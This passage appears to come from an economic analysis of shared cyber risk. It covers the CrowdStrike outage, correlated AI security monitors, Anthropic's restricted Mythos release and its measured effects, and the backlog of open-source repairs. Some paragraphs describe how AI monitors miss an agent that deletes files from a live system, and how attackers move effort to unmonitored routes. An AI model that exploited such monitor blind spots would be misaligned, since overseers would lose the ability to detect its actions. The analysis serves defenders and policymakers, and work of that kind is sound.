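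The problem is worse in computer networks. A bag can destroy only one plane, but an intruder who gets into one machine can often reach all the others. Kunreuther and Heal show how much this difference matters as a group grows. With p, q and L as before and ten airlines, an airline that expects no others to screen would pay up to 14.7 for screening, slightly more than it would with two airlines. With ten computers, any of which can infect all the rest, the owner of one would pay only 0.8 for protection. The amount the owner would pay approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines rises, even though the same protection would be worth 20 if everybody else had it.

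The result depends on the kind of protection. El Al screened transferred bags as well as its own, so other airlines' carelessness could not hurt it. A computer that doesn't trust traffic just because it comes from inside the network is similarly protected. Heal and Kunreuther put this kind of protection in a separate class, along with fully effective vaccines, where the incentives are reversed. As more actors protect themselves, the remaining ones face less danger, so the last few are tempted to free ride.

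In both classes, one actor's precaution makes the others safer, which is the reverse of displacement. A single measure can protect some actors and displace attacks onto others. If a firm requires a second proof of identity at login, a criminal who wanted its money may try another firm, while an intruder who wanted to reach its customers through it may be blocked. The firm's customers gain and its competitors may lose, so whether the total effect is good or bad depends on how many attacks are of each kind.

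### How a few members can move the rest

Where two outcomes are stable, persuading some of the members may be enough. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three airlines, in which losing a plane costs 1,000. Screening costs the first two airlines 85 each and the third 200. The third poses the greatest risk to the others because, if it doesn't screen, each of them has a 0.3 chance of losing a plane to one of its bags, compared with 0.1 for a bag from either of the first two.

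If nobody screens, the first two airlines each expect to lose 433 and the third 352. Screening alone would be worth 63 to either of the first two, less than the 85 it costs. But if a government or a trade association makes the third airline screen, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the others. Both then screen voluntarily, and the three airlines pay 85, 85 and 200. All three are better off than if nobody screened, including the one that was forced to. The first two would also gain by paying the third to start screening.

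This is called tipping, and a group whose decision to invest leads everyone else to invest is a critical coalition. Under Heal and Kunreuther's assumptions, the smallest such group is also the cheapest to persuade, and it consists of the members who endanger others most. These may differ from the members in most danger themselves, whom a charity or subsidy scheme would naturally help first. Displacement can help bring in the remaining members, because airlines that still don't screen have a further reason to start if terrorists turn to them.

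Tipping also assumes that a target can be destroyed only once, which fits aircraft better than computers. A neighbour's bomb can therefore make an airline's own screening pointless. Losses from cyberattacks often add up. A hospital attacked in March and again in June pays to recover twice, and preventing the first attack would have been worth the money regardless of the second. If losses add up completely, protection is worth pL to its buyer whatever the neighbours do, and Heal and Kunreuther prove that no critical coalition then exists.

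### When nobody can tip the others

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study a financial system of this second kind. They focus mainly on AI agents, which are models that take actions such as moving money or changing code, but their result on prevention applies to any network in which a compromise can spread.

Each institution in their model chooses a level of prevention between 0 and 1, and each further step costs more than the last. Its danger is the sum of what starts at home and what arrives along every path through the network, with each link on the path weakening the danger by a factor t. An institution deciding alone counts the harm to itself, including any that goes out and comes back. It ignores the harm that it passes on. Its prevention therefore falls short of the best level for the system by

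(wλ0/κ) × R

where w is the loss from a compromise, λ0 is the danger that starts at each institution, κ measures how steeply the cost of prevention rises, and R is the institution's total reach to others.

Suppose a compromise at a payments supplier can spread to ten banks, but a compromise at a bank can't spread to anyone. With w = 1, λ0 = 0.25, κ = 2 and t = 0.12, values that Nagaraj and Lee use, the supplier and the banks each choose a prevention level of 0.125. That is exactly right for the banks, but the supplier's reach is 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, so it should have chosen 0.275, which is 0.15 higher and more than twice as much. Because only the supplier underinvests, a rule that raised everyone's prevention equally would waste the banks' money.

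In a simulated network of 200 firms with about six outgoing links each, making every firm adopt the level of prevention that is best for the system cuts expected harm by 39.1 per cent. That figure leaves out the cost of the extra prevention, which would reduce the gain but not eliminate it. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration, so the 39.1 per cent is not an estimate for any real financial system. They have better evidence that real networks are lopsided, citing work by Eisenbach and colleagues which found that an attack on the five most active banks in America's wholesale payment system would affect about a third of the network by value.

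Nagaraj and Lee stress that the institutions in their model cannot tip one another into a different choice. Because the dangers add up, each institution's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so a joint promise to do better would change nothing. The only remedies in the model are to require more prevention or to cut the connections. Real institutions probably lie between this case and the airlines. A bank that is already offline gains little from stopping a second intruder that day but a good deal from stopping one the next month.

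The model also assumes that threats arrive at a fixed rate and that no attacker targets the least protected bank. If attackers do choose their targets, institutions have the extra motive to spend that Acemoglu and colleagues described, and the shortfall in spending could shrink or even become an excess. A regulator would need to know which kind of attack was more common and which institutions could infect which others.

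Cutting connections requires less information and can greatly limit the damage. Nagaraj and Lee consider a network in which each compromised member infects two others on average, so that one well-placed intrusion eventually reaches 80 per cent of members. Dividing the network into four sealed parts limits the damage to 20 per cent, and sixteen parts limit it to 5 per cent. These figures assume that the attacker gets into only one part. An attacker who enters four of the sixteen can still reach 20 per cent of members, and cheap AI labour makes several simultaneous break-ins easier. The division also gives little protection if the parts share administrator passwords, because an intruder can use them to move from one part to another.

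### One product for a hundred firms

Connected firms can infect one another, but even unconnected firms can fail together if they all depend on one product, like the ten hospitals in the earlier example.

If 100 firms have separate defences that each fail independently in 1 per cent of years, one firm fails a year on average, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. If they all switch to a shared defence that fails in 0.5 per cent of years, the average falls to half a failure a year, but all 100 firms fail together about once every 200 years.

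Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse a firm's failure is when all the others have failed too. If an outage costs a firm $1 million on its own and k times as much when all 100 firms are down, outages cost an average of $1 million a year with separate defences and $0.5 million × k with the shared product. The shared product is therefore better if k is below 2. For ten online shoe shops, k might even be below 1, since customers who can't buy shoes anywhere today will buy them tomorrow. For hospitals or banks in one region, k could be far above 2, because they rely on each other as backups.

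If a simultaneous outage does k times as much harm per firm as an isolated one, a shared defence is worth having only if it fails less than 1/k as often as separate defences. If separate defences fail in 1 per cent of years and k is ten, the shared one must fail in less than 0.1 per cent. No single buyer has a reason to apply this test. Each buys because its own risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the extra harm from simultaneous failure falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision.

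### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update to Falcon, its product that watches for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations. The update, not an attacker, made the computers crash, and many could not restart.

A product's share of all computers is a poor guide to how much would stop if it failed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike had about 29,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*, and many of them ran services that other people depended on. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals, stock markets and emergency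 services, and CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a small mismatch between the software on customers' computers and a type of detection rule that the company had introduced in February. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to look there. One of the rules in the July update required a particular value, and the software tried to read an item that wasn't there. Because this part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

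Several checks could have caught the mistake. CrowdStrike's tests accepted any value in the 21st position, and the program that validated new rules assumed that all 21 pieces would be there. Most importantly, the company did not send the rules to a small group of customers first. It wanted to respond to new attacks quickly, but this meant that the fault also reached everybody quickly. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the affected product's Windows installations were running again.

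CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added the missing checks and began to release new rules in stages. It also let customers decide when and where to accept them. If the first stage had covered 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, and the company had stopped there, 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But customers in the last stage wait longer for protection against a new attack.

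Microsoft responded to the outage four months later with an initiative to make Windows more resilient, which requires makers of security products to release updates gradually. It also set out to let those products run outside the kernel, where a crash stops the product but not the computer. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised selected security companies a first private version the following month. Early in 2026, CIO Dive wrote that customers might wait years for results, but the platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November, according to Microsoft's *What's next*.

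Security products that leave the kernel lose some of their power. Windows experts told CIO Dive that a product in the kernel can stop a malicious program before it does anything, while one outside may detect it too late. Malicious software can also interfere more easily with a product outside the kernel. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, which works with Microsoft on the change, thinks some software will most likely stay in the kernel while some runs outside it. Microsoft itself describes the new platform as reducing reliance on the kernel.

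These changes make a faulty update less damaging and slower to spread. They do not reduce the number of organisations that rely on one supplier, so a flaw that stays hidden through the early stages could still reach all of them. The outage alone does not show that customers were wrong to choose Falcon, because judging that would also require an estimate of the attacks the software had prevented.

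### Many institutions, one defensive AI

Security companies increasingly build their products on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that a handful of developers supply. Two banks with different security products may therefore depend on the same model. A faulty update to that model could affect both banks, and the model may also fail to detect the same attack at both.

Nagaraj and Lee put this in a formula. N monitors watch for an attack, and somebody averages their readings. Each monitor's reading has an error of variance σ², and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average is

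σ² × [(1 − r)/N + r]

With r = 0, the errors are independent, and ten monitors cut the variance to a tenth of the original. With r = 0.3, ten monitors cut it to 0.37 of the original and a hundred cut it to 0.31. Adding more monitors never brings it below 0.3, so four independent monitors, at 0.25, do better than a million with r = 0.3. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that buying more copies of the same AI monitor gives no extra protection against the weakness the copies share.

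The mathematics is standard, and the important assumption is that monitors built on one foundation model make correlated errors. That is plausible, but the economists do not measure the correlation, r, and it could differ a great deal between kinds of attack. Two products that use the same model may also monitor different data, such as emails and payments. A high correlation only slows detection, but detection fails entirely if no monitor records the relevant information. Nagaraj and Lee describe monitors that count how many files an AI agent deletes but never record which files they are. Any number of such monitors cannot detect an agent that deletes the usual number of files from the live system instead of a test copy.

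Sharing also makes the supplier a more attractive target. In another result from Nagaraj and Lee, an attacker chooses between one ordinary firm and a supplier whose failure harms every customer. The supplier is harder to break into and more likely to provoke retaliation, but the damage grows with each customer while the difficulty and the risk of retaliation stay the same. With the values they choose, an attacker who wants money and fears retaliation prefers the supplier once it has 36 customers. An attacker who mainly wants disruption prefers it once it has five, and may not appear in the records until an attack succeeds.

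The assumption that the attacker's costs stay the same as a supplier grows may be wrong. A supplier with a thousand customers can spread the cost of security over all of them and may be much harder to break into than one with ten. If its defences improve fast enough as it grows, the attacker will never prefer it as a target. That depends on how much of its revenue the supplier spends on security, and it has a reason to spend too little because most of the damage from its failure would fall on others.

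Nagaraj and Lee warn against using defensive AI mainly for detection. They assume that an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a monitored route and a hidden one. As detection improves in their example, the share of effort on the hidden route rises from 14 per cent to nearly 100, and the harm done through it rises from 0.15 to 0.40. But their formulas also imply that total harm falls from about 1.08 to 0.40, because most of the harm used to come through the monitored route. Better detection therefore does more harm than good in this example only if a unit of harm through the hidden route is much worse than a unit through the monitored one. They believe it is, because they assign the irreversible disasters to the hidden route.

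### Why a good shared product may still be the better choice

The monitor formula implies that a shared product with a fifth of the error variance of poorer ones is as good as the average of five independent poor monitors, even if all its copies make exactly the same mistakes. A firm that could afford only two of the poor monitors would be better protected by the shared product. Most small organisations run one security product and have no staff to combine results from several, so the accuracy of that product matters much more to them than whether their neighbours also use it.

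Separate defences can also be less varied than they appear. A hundred hospitals that each assembled their own would probably use many of the same operating systems and free software libraries, so their defences might still fail together. Individual failures would also be more common. An organisation with few security staff may realistically have to choose between a widely used product and almost no protection, because it cannot build separate defences as reliable as those in the example of the 100 firms, which fail in only 1 per cent of years.

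The 100 firms could also split equally between two unrelated products, each of which fails in 0.5 per cent of years. The average would still be half a firm failure a year. Half the firms would fail together about once a century, but all 100 would fail in the same year only once in 40,000 years. In most outages, 50 working firms could take over from the other 50. This would keep nearly all the benefit of a good product, provided that the two are unrelated. Buyers are badly placed to arrange this split, because each wants the better product and few can find out which foundation model either one uses.

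## Giving the strongest defensive AI to selected organizations first

The developer of a foundation model can decide who may use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This kind of restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start over attackers. It also gives some defenders a head start over others, and those without access may become easier targets.

### Who received the model

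Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April with twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it, but Anthropic did not name them.

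The partners could search their own products and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

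Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of around 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied any shortage and said it was discussing new members with the government, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

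On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covers power, water, health care, communications and hardware, sectors the first group hardly represented. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

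Anthropic chose the members itself, looking for organisations where a successful attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A rural hospital would not meet that standard, but the company that makes its patient records system might.

Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, an economic study of the programme, that Chinese and Russian firms could not join at any stage because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers, who earn rewards called bug bounties for finding flaws in other companies' software, did not receive the model either.

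### The case for choosing and the case against

Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards against misuse. It also said that, to its knowledge, nobody yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. If both beliefs were right, a general release would have helped attackers immediately, but withholding the model from everyone would have left defenders without it during the months when they could get ahead.

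Starting with large suppliers also makes sense when time is short, because their repairs can reach many users. But this leaves out software that only a few organisations use.

One objection is that a private company should not decide whose software gets the best protection. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control imposed by a firm instead of a government. Anthropic also had commercial ties to firms it chose, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to its models through their cloud services. Two other partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security companies that were not launch partners. This does not show that Anthropic chose badly, since much of the world depends on these firms' software. But outsiders cannot check whether a different selection would have protected more people. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from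 government and industry might be the best place for such work in the medium term.

A separate worry is that defenders will come to depend on a few leading developers. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue that this is unsafe because those developers control the price, the access and how far anyone can inspect the model. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's public model at the time. A developer or a government can also withdraw access, as the American government did with two later Anthropic models that June. Pesoli and colleagues recommend combining several models, including open-weight ones, with older methods of testing software.

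A third objection is that the restriction would soon achieve nothing. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that they no longer think anyone can keep these capabilities from malicious users. How much the restriction affected attackers and the defenders without access depends on how far ahead of other models Mythos was.

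### How large the advantage was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a working way to use the flaw in an attack. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that the partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead.

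In other tests, the two developers' models had performed about equally well. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, seemed just as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI says such results arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos and because both models were already near the maximum score on several older benchmarks. On ExploitBench, a newer and harder test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

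Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is much less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed serious flaws at a rate 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending on the search for flaws also surged in those months, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, both of which save staff time.

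These findings support the restriction more than its critics acknowledge. The restricted model's clearest lead over public models was in exploit development, the skill an attacker needs most. Defenders outside the programme could still search for flaws with public models if they had the money and staff, though they would spend more time on false alarms.

Uren is right that such a lead does not last, but in June it was too early to call it "moot". GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model released that month, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench. British government testers estimated that it and another Chinese model were four to seven months behind American models on cyber tasks. A lead of several months is worth having if defenders use it to make repairs.

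### What the selected firms did with it

Mosk measured this from the public record of software flaws. Each disclosed flaw normally receives a standard identifier, and its record lists the date, the products affected and often who found it. His main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. He compares 13 firms with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. The Chinese firms are useful for comparison because none of them could gain access later, whereas many other firms may have gained it in June.

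For each firm and month, Mosk estimates

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is the number of flaws disclosed, and access is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for Microsoft always disclosing more flaws than a small maker of routers, and the month effect for anything that changed disclosures everywhere. That leaves β as the extra growth at the firms with access.

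He finds a β of 0.784, an increase of about 120 per cent in disclosed flaws. The firms with access had each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, and the estimate amounts to about 36 more. High-impact flaws increased most, to about two and a half times their previous number. The increase came from flaws published within three months of receiving an identifier, which suggests that firms were not simply releasing old reports they had held back. The firms' own teams also found about 32 flaws a month per firm, compared with 4 before.

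The average combines very different results. Google disclosed 70 flaws a month before the launch and 671 a month from June to September, while the Linux Foundation went from about 9 to 9.5.

Chinese firms differ from American ones in size and disclosure rules, so Mosk also makes a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Relative to these firms, the increase is only about 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 5 per cent to a doubling. A second test, designed for small numbers of firms, gives a clearer result. This comparison has to stop in May, before the programme expanded, so it covers only two months of access. The effect measured against the Chinese firms was also small in those months and grew later. Some of the 26 firms may also have been among the 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

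Neither comparison isolates the model's effect, because the partners also received credits and had a strong reason to look. Public models were improving too. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and Chinese firms could not use that either. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February, the increase he attributes to Mythos falls from 120 to about 63 per cent. That adjustment probably removes too much, because it also includes the rise in March, when many partners were already using Mythos.

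More disclosures are useful only if repairs keep up. The firms repaired flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a large outside programme, no more slowly than before. But the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so much of what the model found had not yet been disclosed.

### The researchers who moved elsewhere

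An independent researcher who finds flaws in Google's software earns less if Google's own team, helped by Mythos, finds them first. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024, and measured how much of their work that year was on the selected firms' code. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it than expected, based on a comparison with similar researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws as expected in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Their chance of being active in a given month did not change, so they had not given up.

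Better protection at one firm leads defenders who look for and report flaws to move to less protected firms. This has the opposite effect from displacing burglars, because vendors outside the programme get extra help without paying for the model.

This help is small, however. The 981 researchers who had done more than half their 2024 work on the selected firms' code had each been finding a flaw elsewhere only about once every four years, on average. If the full effect applied to all of them, they would together report about 28 more flaws a month in other vendors' code, compared with the more than 3,000 a month that the world outside the selected firms and China was disclosing before the launch.

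Outside reports to the selected firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Many of these newcomers may have been using public AI models, though Mosk does not test this. Established specialists moved away from the selected firms, and other vendors gained some experienced researchers as a result. But more newcomers arrived than specialists left, so the selected firms did not lose outside help overall.

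The timing is also a reason for doubt. Established researchers' reports on the selected firms' code were already declining slowly in 2025, and that trend may explain part of the later fall. The shift to other code strengthened only after the June expansion. Mosk's evidence that private defence helped outsiders through this route is reasonable but limited.

### What attackers did

Published flaws can also help attackers, so Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited, one from the American government's cybersecurity agency and one from the security company VulnCheck. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the selected firms' disclosed flaws than before, though not every comparison shows this clearly.

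| Share of the selected firms' flaws | Change relative to Chinese firms, in percentage points | Change relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | −0.92, from 1.42% | −0.61, from 1.64% (could be chance) |
| Exploited within three months | −0.78, from 1.73% (could be chance) | −1.24, from 1.89% |
| Already exploited when published (zero-days) | −0.85, from 1.20% | −0.87, from 1.42% |

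The share could have fallen without attackers exploiting fewer flaws. If the 13 firms disclose 380 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6.5 of them, the share is 1.7 per cent. If the firms then find and publish another 470 that no attacker was using, the share drops below 0.8 per cent, even though attackers exploit as many flaws as before. Something close to this seems to have happened, since the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established".

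A stronger claim would be that the firms were finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used. If so, the number of zero-days should have fallen, and it did not. This is weak evidence against the claim, because attackers had probably prepared most of those months' zero-days before the launch, and the selected firms see only about four a month. The change in the number of flaws exploited within three months is also uncertain, and could be anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40 per cent, relative to the non-Chinese firms.

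The results count against a serious worry about the programme, that publishing more flaws would lead to more attacks. Attackers had hundreds of extra published flaws to choose from every month. Public exploit code for the selected firms' flaws increased by about two thirds relative to the non-Chinese firms, but known exploitation did not increase with it. Attackers may not have had time to exploit so many flaws.

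Mosk does not test whether attacks on firms without access rose, so his study does not show whether better protection at Microsoft or Google displaced attacks to other targets.

Mosk's comparisons could hide such a shift, because attacks that moved from the selected firms to the 26 others would look like a success for Mythos. Gonzalez-Navarro's study of Mexican car thefts was designed to avoid this problem. Mosk's counts show no clear relative change, which is mild evidence against a large shift to those 26 firms but no evidence either way about the thousands of smaller vendors.

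Displacement would be hard to see in these data anyway, for two reasons. First, the catalogues count exploited flaws rather than victims, so the count would not change if criminals used one old Windows flaw to attack a thousand clinics instead of ten. Second, evidence arrives late for some of the excluded firms. When attackers exploit a flaw in a Chinese product, the first public evidence appears a median of 175 days after publication, and Mosk's data end less than seven months after the launch.

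A proper test would track vendors without access, counting the exploited flaws in their products and the organisations attacked through them. It would look most closely at products that attackers could target instead of the newly protected ones. For example, an attacker trying to get into company networks might switch from a selected firm's firewall to one from a vendor outside the programme.

### Identity checks instead of invitations

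A developer can also let anyone apply and check who they are. OpenAI took this approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, which sorts users by identity and purpose. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels:

- Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Approved defenders can use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malicious software and checking repairs.
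- A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which permits more, for authorised break-in tests and similar work.

OpenAI illustrates the differences with a publicly known flaw. The standard version refuses to write a demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, but approved defenders can get one. If they ask the model to try the exploit on a live system, it refuses, while GPT-5.5-Cyber runs the test. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Approved defenders still cannot get help with stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems, and users of the most permissive models must protect their accounts against phishing.

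Identity checks remove much of the favouritism from choosing who gets access. A small security company can apply on the same terms as a large one, and applicants do not have to show that an attack on their software would affect 100 million people. But the developer still writes the rules and judges the applications, so the objections to private control and dependence remain.

Wider access also creates more chances for misuse or theft. Suppose each approved organisation has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of letting the model's dangerous abilities reach an attacker. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 0.5 per cent, and with 200 it is about 2 per cent. With 100,000, the expected number of leaks is about ten a year. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so it cannot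 keep the group small for long without leaving most of them out.

If nobody else has a comparable model, one leak could erase the defenders' whole advantage, but once attackers can download something nearly as good, a leak helps them little. It is therefore probably best to limit access to a few members while the lead is large and expand it to many as the lead disappears. This argument supports Glasswing as a temporary measure but gives no reason to keep it small after competitors have caught up.

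Anthropic moved in this direction in October, when it set up three levels of access, all including Claude Mythos 5.1, and invited security professionals to apply (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Individual researchers can apply for the level meant for defensive work, but only organisations can get the one for simulated attacks, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). The Glasswing members moved to the third and least restricted level. Six months after the launch, selected organisations still had an advantage, but many more defenders could ask for a similar model.

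By then Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Two days after the October expansion, Anthropic admitted in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Opening applications does little for an organisation that has nobody to fill in the form or act on the model's findings. Such organisations are more likely to benefit through products they already buy. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic began offering the model's cyber capabilities through security companies. A rural hospital could then benefit from the model without applying for access, but any failure of the model would affect both the hospital and the companies' other customers.

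## Repairs that protect only those who can install them

Finding a software flaw makes nobody safer until someone repairs it and the people who run the software install the repair. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the later steps. Different people handle those steps, often in different organisations and sometimes without pay.

### From suspected flaw to repair

These steps are easiest to follow in open-source software, because Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find there. In May, it reported 23,019 candidate flaws from a search of more than 1,000 projects. The model rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security specialists, mostly at six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those and judged 90.6 per cent to be real and 62.4 per cent to be serious.

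By 2 November the number of candidates had grown to 37,966, according to the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps:

| Step | Who does it | Findings that had got this far |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting a flaw | AI model | 37,966 |
| Checking it | Outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirming it as real | Outside security firms | 6,009 |
| Reporting it | The firms or Anthropic | 5,087 |
| Acknowledging the report | The project's maintainers | 3,635 |
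| Releasing a repair | The project's maintainers | 629 |
| Installing the repair | Everyone who runs the software | Unknown |

Anthropic skipped the outside check for 3,225 of the reports and sent them straight to maintainers, the people who look after a project's code.

Work had piled up in three places. Roughly 28,000 candidates had not been checked or sent to a maintainer. Up to 4,100 confirmed findings, some of them duplicates, had not yet been reported. Maintainers had yet to repair about 4,500 of the flaws reported to them. Openwall (2026) recorded an earlier version of the dashboard in May that showed 97 repairs, so maintainers had released about 100 a month since then. At that pace, the remaining reports would take nearly four years to clear, though many of the unchecked reports will need no repair.

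Anthropic's much more encouraging estimate in May, that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already repaired. At that point, they had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

VulnCheck counts fewer repairs. Its researcher Patrick Garrity reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity writes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, while Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

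The ledger probably understates the number of repairs. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger listed 202 fixes when the dashboard showed 421. Over the next two months, the dashboard's total rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15. Some of this lag may arise because Anthropic keeps the details of a flaw secret for a time after the repair. Garrity has also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic through other public records. Even so, the dashboard's total of 629 repairs is small compared with the 37,966 candidates.

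Organisations that own their code can repair flaws much faster. Companies using one of Anthropic's commercial tools repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the difference largely to their fixing their own code instead of depending on volunteers. Selden (2026) reports in *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem* that Microsoft issued repairs for 1,413 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and for another 1,093 in November. The selected firms that Mosk studied also kept up with outside reports without taking longer to make repairs. The worst delay for large vendors' software is therefore likely to come after the vendor releases the repair.

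### The maintainers' workload

A maintainer who receives a plausible report may have to work out what unfamiliar code does, whether an attacker could reach it, which versions have the flaw and whether a repair would break something else. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a company can budget for this work, while many open-source maintainers do it on nights and weekends. A false report can take as much time as a real one.

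They divide the cost of each accepted repair into parts:

cost per accepted repair = (finding + checking + preparing the repair + review and release) / (number of candidates × share that are real)

Suppose a model produces 100 candidate flaws at $10 each and 20 are real. Checking takes an hour per candidate at $100 an hour, and each real flaw needs another ten hours of work to repair and release. The total is $31,000, or $1,550 per repair. If the model became free to run, the cost per repair would drop only to $1,500. Making the model more accurate would help more. If 50 of the 100 candidates were real, each repair would cost $1,220.

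The 20 per cent in this example is close to the rate Mozilla saw early on with Firefox, where 22 of the 112 reports from an older Anthropic model were real vulnerabilities.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used code library. According to his account, "Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability", the model presented five findings, of which one was a minor vulnerability, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. On 6 November, Stenberg said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34 of them with the help of AI and other tools. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. If each of the 34 reports took between half an hour and two hours, the range that Pesoli and colleagues use, he had spent 17 to 68 hours on them to confirm six minor flaws.

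This rate and the 94.2 per cent of checked findings that Anthropic lists as real measure different things. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's rate includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer will not fix. A reviewer asks whether the bug exists, while Stenberg also has to judge whether it endangers anyone who uses curl. Severity ratings differ too. In September, among findings that both the model and maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious and maintainers 51.3 per cent. Curl is also an unusually well-examined project, so its maintainer should expect a lower yield than most.

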